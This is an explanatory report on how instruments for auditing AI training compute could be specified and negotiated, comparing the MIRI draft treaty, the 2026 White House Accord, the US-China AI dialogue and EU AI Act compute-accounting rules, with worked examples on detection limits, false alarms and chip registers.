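# How instruments for auditing AI training compute are specified and negotiated

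## What must be agreed before AI training can be inspected

Parties to an agreement limiting AI training need some way to check on one another. Most proposals would do this by auditing compute, the calculation that AI chips perform. Inspectors might count the chips, meter their electricity, copy samples of the data that passes between them, read a company's records, or rerun part of a declared calculation to see whether it gives the declared result. The devices, records and rights of access they would use are called audit instruments. For each one, somebody has to specify what it measures, how accurately, and how much it may reveal, and rival governments then have to accept the same text. As of December 2026, no intergovernmental agreement on such instruments is publicly known. The United States and China have a dialogue on advanced AI, but according to The Straits Times' *US and China should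 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described it as a place to exchange testing practices, with a channel for alerts about serious incidents.

### Training runs, clusters and why compute is the target

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, the developer's software sets these weights by giving the model examples or tasks, measuring how far its output falls short, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. The software repeats these steps an enormous number of times. This process is called a training run, and it lasts months for the largest models.

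A run of that size needs a cluster, which is thousands of specialised chips joined by fast links so that they can share one calculation. The data centre is the building around the cluster, with its power supply and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, distinguishes the two terms, and a treaty drafter should too. One data centre can host several clusters, so an inspector who has accounted for one still has to check for others.

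Compute is commonly measured in FLOP or chip-hours. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and it is the unit the industry uses to bill customers. The conversion between them depends on the model of chip and on how busy the software keeps it. For example, a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, would perform about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. (Real runs need more careful formulas.) A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies. A rule might cover every training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or every cluster above a certain number of chips.

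The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by a panel of independent scientists, gives five technical reasons for checking compute rather than another quantity. Advanced AI requires compute, and the amount used in training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physically conspicuous. One country can withhold chips from another, whereas anybody can copy data and algorithms. Compute can also be counted. Finally, few firms hold much of it or make the parts, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues add that accounting for electricity would draw in all its other users, while algorithms and data take up so little space that a prohibited copy could be almost anywhere.

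Still, governments worry about dangerous capabilities, and Baker and colleagues concede that limiting FLOP is not the same as limiting those. Algorithms also improve, so a given capability takes fewer FLOP each year. Baker and colleagues think limiting FLOP probably can't hold back any particular capability indefinitely, but that verification gives others time to understand new frontier capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes that they will, with minimal loss of efficiency, in which case any serious inspection scheme would have to cover small data centres.

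### Provers, verifiers and their instruments

Both groups borrow two terms from computer security. The prover runs the chips and makes claims about their use, and the verifier checks those claims. The prover is a company under domestic regulation and a government under a treaty, in which case the government has to make its own companies comply. The verifier can be the other government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces, or a third party such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a treaty between two AI powers, each government would be both prover and verifier, so every clause that lets it see more of its rival's work also exposes its own laboratories to the same scrutiny.

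The instruments fall into three groups according to how much they reveal. Sensing uses physical evidence such as power draw, heat, and satellite images of buildings and substations. States can do some of this without permission through their own intelligence sources, known in arms control as national technical means. Measurement examines the computation more closely. It includes checking the number of chips against a register and using network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Instead of handing over the data, a tap can store a short cryptographic fingerprint of them, called a commitment, so that the inspected party cannot alter the record undetected before a later check. Data access reveals the most. It covers logs, training code and re-execution, which means running a declared computation again.

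Cheap and discreet instruments tend to provide little information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that a tamper-detecting power meter cannot be used to verify anything internal to the computation. Outside observation is also limited. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot reliably learn in any detail what a rival's chips are computing unless the rival cooperates. The rival has good reason to hold back, because anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights has the product of the whole training run.

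### Four claims to check

Suppose a prover has to declare, in confidence, which large clusters it owns and what it ran on them. Baker and colleagues start from such declarations and divide the verifier's job into four checks:

- Declared uses are described accurately. If a company states that it trained a certain model on certain data, the verifier can re-execute randomly chosen segments on chips it trusts and compare the results.
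- Declared uses obey the rules. A prover can be perfectly honest about a run that went over the threshold or skipped a required safety test, perhaps hoping that nobody will notice.
- Declared clusters have no hidden uses. Here the verifier estimates all the work that the chips did, from power readings for instance, and asks whether the declared runs account for it.
- No undeclared clusters exist. One method is to follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

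If all four claims hold, the prover has not used compute in a prohibited way on a large scale. In practice the verifier is never certain of any of them, and a prover who wants to cheat will target the check most likely to fail. A scheme is therefore about as good as its worst check, and an excellent power meter adds little if nobody is tracking chips. An exception is that a prover could split a violation evenly between a declared cluster and a secret one, so that each half is too small to notice. The RAND paper's remedy is a buffer, for example setting the limit for each check at half the limit that the agreement is meant to enforce.

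In that paper, "large scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months. That definition is good enough for research, and the paper leaves the exact figures to policymakers. An inspector cannot use it, because a cluster of 2,000 chips and a cluster of 9,000 both fit. Somebody would also have to bear the cost of moving from one figure to the other.

### What the text has to settle

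A usable specification must state eight things for each instrument: what it measures, its detection limit, its false-alarm rate, where it is placed, who builds and inspects it, what data leave the site, what happens after an anomaly, and how the parties revise the text.

Parties can dispute even the amount of compute used, because no meter measures FLOP directly. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to account for a cluster's work. The verifier can count the hours during which chips were active, estimate operations from the power they drew, or compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. These methods can give different answers for the same cluster, and each can be cheated in a different way. The agreement therefore has to specify both what is measured and how compute is calculated from it.

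Where to place the meters is largely a trade-off between error and cost. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, but they also measure the power used by cooling and everything else in the building, which the verifier has to estimate and subtract. Metering each chip removes that error but may require redesigning servers and installing thousands of devices. The same clause should cover the timing of readings. If the prover knows when a reading will take place, it can slow the chips down just beforehand, so readings have to be either frequent or random.

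The prover and verifier must agree on who builds the device, because the prover fears it could contain a hidden transmitter and the verifier fears it could be rigged to give false readings. Baker and colleagues suggest using one simple, open design that both sides have vetted. The prover could scan the devices and take apart a random sample, and the verifier could inspect their enclosures for signs of tampering. Negotiators would still have to settle how many devices the prover may dismantle, who supplies the replacements, and whether the cluster may run in the meantime.

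Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for handling the data, since inspectors read device logs on site while the facility's owner watches. For analysing something as sensitive as training code, the proposal is a small trusted cluster that both sides physically secure. The cluster can take in a large amount of information but outputs only a brief answer, such as "compliant". Arms control specialists call this kind of equipment an information barrier. The agreement has to list the permitted answers, because a long enough series of yes-or-no answers could leak a lot of information.

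An odd reading proves little by itself, so the parties need to agree on how to respond to one. The RAND paper lists steps of rising severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, a narrow use of more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster, and partial penalties. If the agreement doesn't specify these steps, the two governments will have to negotiate them after one has accused the other. Revising the agreement also matters more than in most arms control, because chips and algorithms change quickly. A threshold in FLOP that covers only the most advanced models this year will cover many ordinary ones later, and a new generation of chips can invalidate the conversion from power to operations.

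### The plutonium standard

Nuclear inspection already has written numbers of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The 2022 edition of its Safeguards Glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material for which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. How quickly the agency must detect a diversion depends on the estimated time needed to turn the material into weapon components, which is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel.

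The agency also fixes how hard to look. It commonly plans its sampling for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, and the number of items to check follows from a formula:

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items in store, $\beta$ is the probability of missing the diversion, and $D$ is the number of items a thief would have to take to reach the significant quantity. If a store holds 100 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a thief needs four cans. Inspectors must check 44 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one tampered can, 16 for a 50% chance, and 6 for a 20% chance. This assumes that they recognise a tampered can when they measure it. The glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitably small probability of raising an alarm when nothing is missing.

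This is useful to a negotiator because it turns an argument about trust into one about how many cans to open. AI has no equivalent of the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium. A compute threshold is the obvious candidate, but the compute that a given capability requires changes from year to year, unlike the physics of plutonium.

### Strict limits and false alarms

The detection limit is the largest violation that an instrument could miss. A noisy instrument could in principle miss a violation of any size, so a specification has to attach a probability to the limit. Suppose the verifier uses power readings to estimate the invented cluster's 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, with an error of 5% (one standard deviation). Each quarter, the verifier subtracts the declared work from the estimate. For an honest prover the difference should be zero, but the error will make it vary above and below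 zero. The parties must choose how large a surplus triggers an alarm.

Say they want to catch a hidden run that takes up 10% of the cluster, with a probability of 90%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the alarm has to go off at a surplus of just 3.6%, and then an honest prover will set it off in 24% of quarters, or about once a year. Raising the alarm level brings relief from false alarms and makes room for larger violations:

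| Surplus that triggers an alarm | Chance of a false alarm per quarter | False alarms per year across 50 honest clusters | Hidden use caught with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 24% | 47 | 10% of the cluster (3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) |
| 10% | 2.3% | 5 | 16% (5.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) |
| 11.6% | 1% | 2 | 18% (5.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) |
| 15% | 0.13% | 0.3 | 21% (6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) |

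Every row of the table trades false alarms against missed violations. At the top, 47 false alarms a year would mean 47 demands for explanation, some of them leading to more intrusive checks on laboratories that had done nothing wrong, and inspectors could easily miss a real violation among them. At the bottom, a prover could secretly use a seventh of its cluster and would usually go undetected in any given quarter. A government that mainly fears cheating will prefer the top of the table, while one that mainly fears espionage will prefer the bottom.

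More accurate measurement, where possible, would reduce both missed diversions and false alarms. Averaging four quarters of measurements would halve a purely random error from 5% to 2.5%. The verifier could then detect a steady 10% diversion with 90% probability and a 1% false alarm rate, but it would need a year of data. Averaging would not reduce what the IAEA calls systematic error, which stays the same from one measurement to the next.

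AI clusters are prone to this sort of error. Suppose the verifier counts chip-hours and assumes that chips achieve 50% of their theoretical speed, but an honest prover's software achieves only 40%. The declared work then explains four-fifths of the chip-hours, and each quarter the remaining fifth looks like a hidden run. If the verifier assumes 40% instead, a prover that has reached 50% without disclosing it can finish its declared work in four-fifths of the time and use the rest for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues propose using a realistic estimate rather than an extreme one and giving technical help to provers that fall short of it, perhaps with compensation. That could work, but it would require one government to help a rival's AI companies improve their software.

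The 5% in this example is invented, and real negotiators would need a measured figure. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the instruments do not exist yet or have not been tested by people trying to defeat them. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computations cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Experts disagree even more about verification features built into the computing hardware. Estimates from the experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

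## Agreement texts of 2025 and 2026 and how much they specify

A draft treaty that no government has endorsed specifies far more about inspection than either of the AI arrangements the US government has since entered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. The two official arrangements, both from September 2026, are the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment by six American companies, and the US-China dialogue on advanced AI.

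The table compares all three with the eight things a usable specification must state. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia.

| | MIRI draft | White House Accord | US-China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | FLOP per training run, chips per cluster | Whether a company's safety controls work | Serious incidents, as each side reports them |
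| Detection limit | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| False-alarm rate | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Where checks take place | Declared sites with more than 16 H100-equivalents | Inside each company | None announced |
| Who inspects | International staff, plus US and Chinese inspectors | An auditor that the company hires | Nobody announced |
| What data leave the site | No storage devices, but copies of models on request | Reports to a board committee | Incident alerts, testing practices |
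| What follows an anomaly | A reply within 5 days, then possibly inspection, sanctions or force | The company fixes the problem | An alert to the other government |
| Who revises the text | The US and China, by consensus | The companies meet to set standards | Not stated |

None of the texts in the table specifies detection limits or false alarms, so even the MIRI draft leaves much of the technical negotiation still to do. Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses and leave many definitions for later annexes.

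### The MIRI draft's thresholds

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model, but nobody can confidently predict those beforehand, so they limit compute. Their draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need prior approval, and smaller runs do not. A separate ban, with a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, covers further training of existing models, many of which have public weights that no treaty can recall.

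These limits are low. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. The hypothetical 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass that mark in under three days.

One clause in the draft specifies how to count operations at different levels of precision, which a vaguer text would leave open to dispute. Chips such as the H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones, so a developer could argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half. Under the draft, the official figure is either the raw number of operations or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers get no extra allowance by switching to a less precise format.

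But the draft doesn't state how accurately anyone has to measure the total, which is a serious gap with thresholds this low. A banned run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take up only 3.2% of the invented cluster's work over 90 days. If power readings have a 5% error, as before, and the verifier sets the alarm so that an honest prover triggers it in 1% of quarters, the verifier would catch the banned run about one time in twenty. To catch it nine times in ten at the same false-alarm rate, the verifier would have to reduce the error to about 0.9%.

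Power readings are only one item on the draft's list of methods, which also includes resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms built into the chips and re-execution of declared work. An international technical body would choose among them. It could also restrict the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much more traffic between chips than inference, which is the running of a finished model. Slow cables could therefore make a banned run impractical without anyone having to measure FLOP precisely, at least until somebody finds a way to train over slow connections. (The draft restricts research into that too.)

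If the technical body decides that its methods can't provide enough assurance about a cluster, the owner has to switch the chips off. This gives the owner a strong reason to help improve the instruments.

### Who can change the numbers and who can inspect

The head of the technical body can change the FLOP thresholds or the cluster size immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Other countries can recommend amendments, but the council can ignore them.

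Requiring consensus makes the limits as hard to tighten as to weaken, which could quickly become a problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, by the first review conference, three years in, the ban's threshold would have to drop from 10<sup>24</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to have the same effect, and the 16-chip limit to less than one chip. The draft also restricts research on training methods, mainly because the compute limits would otherwise soon lose their usefulness. Checks on this research include interviewing researchers and stationing auditors from both powers inside high-risk organisations.

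The inspection clause has a similar weakness, because as drafted the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. A country that suspects a hidden cluster can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to the suspected site. The council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and no clause excludes the suspected country from the decision. The host must then grant access within 24 hours of the council's call, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Both the host and the accuser must accept the inspectors, and no country has to admit more than 20 such inspections a year.

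Using force requires no such approval. A country with credible evidence that another is developing superintelligence may, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The draft therefore makes a visit procedurally harder than an air strike. The threat of a strike might persuade the suspected country to consent to a visit, but a country that feared espionage more than attack could still refuse. A negotiator would probably want to reverse the two rules.

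The clauses on data are also in tension with one another. For a run that needs approval, inspectors see all the training code and data under supervision and may not take storage devices out of the building. But the inspected country must give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished model. Another clause requires the technical body to pass everything relevant to compliance to the United States and China unfiltered, while a third bars countries from gaining access to models they did not train. A laboratory's most valuable file could therefore reach its rival, depending on whether a copy of a model counts as information or as access.

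### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The one-page text describes four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor then makes an independent assessment, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports.

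None of the reported clauses mentions chips, data centres or an amount of compute. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a company with modest controls could pass if they worked as designed. The reported text gives the auditor no right to see training code, logs or weights, so access would depend on the contract the company offers.

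National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord also doesn't name the auditors, set technical standards for what they must test, provide for penalties, or designate a supervising agency. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the companies need not use the same auditor or testing method. Two auditors could therefore examine two companies in entirely different ways, and the results would not be comparable.

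A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments is harsher in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The committee negotiates binding agreements with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official objects that the Accord's signatories merely "believe" that companies "should" adopt the four layers, so nobody can show that a company is in breach. This slightly understates the commitment, because a later sentence commits the companies to carrying out the controls whether or not the law requires them. But nobody can test whether they have done so until someone defines an adequate control.

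CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord met White House officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by the same day. Each company therefore has to choose its auditor a month before the standards are due. This may be harmless if the auditor helps to write the standards, but it also lets a company pick an auditor whose methods it already likes.

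In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues would station auditors from a rival government inside high-risk organisations. Unlike a visiting auditor, who mostly sees what the company presents, an embedded auditor can watch the daily work and notice a project that management never mentioned. Few laboratories would willingly admit such an auditor, and a treaty would need rules on what the auditor may read, copy and report home.

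### The US-China dialogue

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in late September 2026 to continue talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

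That threshold would itself be a small specification. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The first rule would produce many more notifications than the second. Under either rule, the notifying government would decide what happened and what to disclose, and the other government could not check.

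The agenda is narrow, and the specialists did not expect the two powers to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Treasury Secretary Bessent forecast an exchange of testing practices in the 10 November speech that The Straits Times reported. The exchange would help each side understand how the other evaluates models, but it wouldn't give either side access to the other's models.

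Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, the main AI result was an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only a general appeal by Xi to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*).

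None of these accounts mentions talk of verification or reports an outcome from the dialogue. Officials may have raised verification privately, but a secret negotiation over inspectors seems unlikely, because Trump praised AI as "almost completely good" on his visit to Shenzhen and has declared that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of it.

Scher and colleagues sketch a path from the present to their treaty, and the dialogue is near the start. The first stage is joint declarations and early research on verification. In the second, the two governments open secure channels between senior officials, which the incident channel resembles. They also exchange yearly confidential disclosures of data centre locations and capacities, and notify each other before large training runs. The two sides test verification methods only in the third stage. Neither government has announced anything like the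 yearly disclosures, which would be the first step towards a register of chips.

### How a chip register would work

A register lists the location of every AI chip in clusters above a minimum size. The MIRI draft requires owners to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Few individuals own that much hardware, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so an unregistered cluster would be too slow to be of much use to someone violating the agreement. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips, a minimum more than a hundred times higher.

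Owners would report first to their own government. Officials would compare these reports with several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers, and investigate any chips missing from the reports. Each government would then submit its register to the technical body, listing the type, quantity and location of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Inspectors would visit the sites to confirm the entries. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters would move their chips into shared, monitored buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

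To keep the register accurate, governments would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed. A broken chip would count as a working one until somebody certified its destruction. Otherwise, a company with 100,000 chips could write off 1% of them each year without proof and assemble an unrecorded cluster of 1,000 chips, which would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 12 days.

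Checking the number of chips at a declared site takes little work, because inspectors can examine a random sample. The IAEA's formula for sampling cans of plutonium works equally well for chips. If the register lists 10,000 chips and the prover has removed 1,000, inspectors need to examine only 23 positions for a 90% chance of finding at least one chip missing. If the prover has removed 100, they need to examine 228. If it has removed 17, just enough to form an undeclared cluster, they need to examine 1,267. These sample sizes assume that inspectors can recognise a fake. A dead circuit board with a copied serial number would fool an inspector who only read labels, so the specification should require a test that only a genuine, working chip can pass.

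### Finding clusters that nobody declared

Hidden clusters are much harder to detect. For each cluster size, Scher and colleagues rate the available methods as very useful, somewhat useful but unreliable, or no real help. The last column of the table lists methods they consider very useful to a foreign verifier.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Target for registration | Very useful to a foreign verifier |
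|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers, satellites, power monitoring |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same, plus black-market monitoring |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers, black-market monitoring |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | The same as for 1,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | The same, without inspections |

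For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, each date falls just before a cluster of that size could finish a banned run started on the first day. But these dates conflict with the draft's own legal deadline, which gives governments 120 days to locate and register every covered cluster, while the timetable allows two years for the smallest. A government that tried its best to comply would therefore probably be in breach from the fifth month, and its rival would have grounds to accuse it.

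The last column also explains why a foreign verifier should worry about medium-sized clusters. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 use 7 megawatts and need a large building with a substation. One hundred use 70 kilowatts, which satellites are unlikely to detect. At that size the verifier depends mostly on informants and on records and visits that the prover's government can obstruct. Some of the ratings look generous. Scher and colleagues consider sales records very useful to foreign verifiers at 100 chips but unreliable for domestic authorities, who would surely have better access to the same records.

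Sales records are far from complete in any case. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If China declared 300,000 such chips, an American inspector could not tell from that estimate whether the list was complete or omitted 700,000. China might also hesitate to document purchases that broke American export rules, particularly as Washington tightened those rules again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. An amnesty for declared chips would help, though it would reward the buyers. China is also developing its own AI chips, and the best sales records for those are in China.

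A limited number of challenge inspections can't make up for poor leads. Suppose intelligence agencies identify 200 suspicious buildings in a country, one of which contains a hidden cluster. Twenty inspections a year would give a 10% chance of finding it in the first year. If the agencies could narrow the list to 20 buildings, the same inspections would be certain to reach the right one. Raising the annual limit would also help, but each extra visit would expose another innocent site to foreign inspectors, and the host would resist.

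Approving training runs in person scales poorly. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires an American and a Chinese inspector to review the code and data and consent in writing before every run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s need a week for a run of that size, which leaves time for a review, but a 10,000-chip cluster needs only 17 minutes, so a busy laboratory could propose runs faster than inspectors can review them. The draft softens the rule with a list of approved techniques, advance acceptance of small changes, and exemptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

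They also hope that mechanisms inside the chips will eventually replace many of the visits. They estimate that secure versions will take two to five years to develop, citing a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues, and knew of no significant progress in the year after the report appeared. Until then, they see little alternative to concentrating the chips in a few places and keeping people there. Most chips are already in relatively few large facilities, so inspectors could cover most of the world's AI compute fairly quickly, but the many small clusters would take up most of their time.

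## Counting compute from company records

Inspectors can learn from a chip register how many chips a company owns, but not what it does with them. The company knows roughly, because its engineers schedule the work and its finance department pays for it. European Union law relies on records of this kind to decide whether a model has crossed a compute threshold. A proposal from November 2026 would go further and use them to show what share of a company's compute goes into making AI more capable. Both approaches start from numbers the company supplies, and in both, the choice of definitions can change the result by more than the allowed error.

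### What counts towards the EU thresholds

The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, published guidelines in July 2025 on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, though they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Two main thresholds apply. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The company behind it, which the Act calls the provider, must then, among other duties, publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce serious dangers to the public and keep the model secure. The provider must notify the Commission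 within two weeks of passing this higher threshold or learning that it will. The deadline can fall before training ends, because companies allocate compute to a large run in advance.

The consultation draft proposed 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for the lower figure, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. The Commission raised it to 10<sup>23</sup> after deciding that the smallest models among its examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover. The figure is only a rule of thumb. For example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

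For the higher threshold, the provider must add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The table applies the Commission's rules to an invented project. Synthetic data are training examples that an AI model has generated.

| Activity | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, nine-tenths of them later discarded | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes |
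| Further training before release | 1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | 0.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Experiments that taught the staff better training methods | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Training an older, larger model that the new one learns to imitate | 20 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |

The items that count add up to 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just over the threshold. Counting every row would give 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Discarded data count because the company had to generate all the samples to pick the best. If the company published its synthetic data, it could leave out the compute used to generate them, and the total would fall to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The Commission makes this exception because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic data from other public data.

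Some of the exceptions are easy to defend. If safety tests counted towards the threshold, a company near it would have a reason to run fewer. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier say accounting rules should not penalise responsible behaviour in this way, and warn that technical ambiguities in recent laws leave loopholes. The exception for the older model would probably worry a treaty negotiator most, because a laboratory could do its most advanced work on a model it keeps to itself and sell a smaller imitation that stays below the threshold.

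### Two formulas and a 30% margin

Providers can calculate training compute from the hardware they used or from the design of the model. The hardware formula is

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

where $C$ is compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is how long they ran in seconds, $H$ is the theoretical peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and $U$ is the average utilisation. For many language models, the formula based on the model's design is

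$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is there because each token requires about two operations per parameter to produce an output and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. This holds for dense models, in which every weight helps to process every token.

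Suppose a company trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, using 10,000 H100s for 28 days. The design formula gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) = 9.6 \times 10^{24}$$

which is just under the systemic-risk threshold. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so the hardware formula gives

$$C = 10{,}000 \times (2.42 \times 10^{6}) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times U = 2.39 \times 10^{25} \times U$$

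and the answer depends on $U$. At 40% utilisation, the two methods agree. At 50%, which is what the European Commission assumes in its own worked examples, the result is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the company has to notify. The guidelines define $U$ only as the average percentage of GPU utilisation (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip). That is vague, because the utilisation figure in Nvidia's standard monitoring software is the share of time in which the chip was running any program at all. On a busy cluster it might be 95%, and a company that put this into the formula would get 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than twice the right answer.

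The design formula can also undercount compute. It leaves out operations whose number grows with the length of text the model takes in at once. This omission hardly matters for short texts but can matter for very long ones. And if a crash forces the company to repeat a week of training, the extra work appears in the chip-hours but may not in the token count.

Providers may use any method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The margin exists partly because they may have to estimate before the run ends. For a run that used 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, any report between 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> is acceptable. A company that reports slightly less than 10<sup>25</sup> may have used as much as 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The extra 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is nearly nine days of training on the cluster in this example.

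A margin this wide is tolerable in EU law because the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities or impact. A treaty that banned training runs above a compute threshold would have no such alternative test unless the parties added one. They would also have to choose one formula and define utilisation. The Commission's guidelines already settle at least one likely dispute by counting all operations equally, so less precise operations count in full, as they do in the MIRI draft.

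### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, and require them to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

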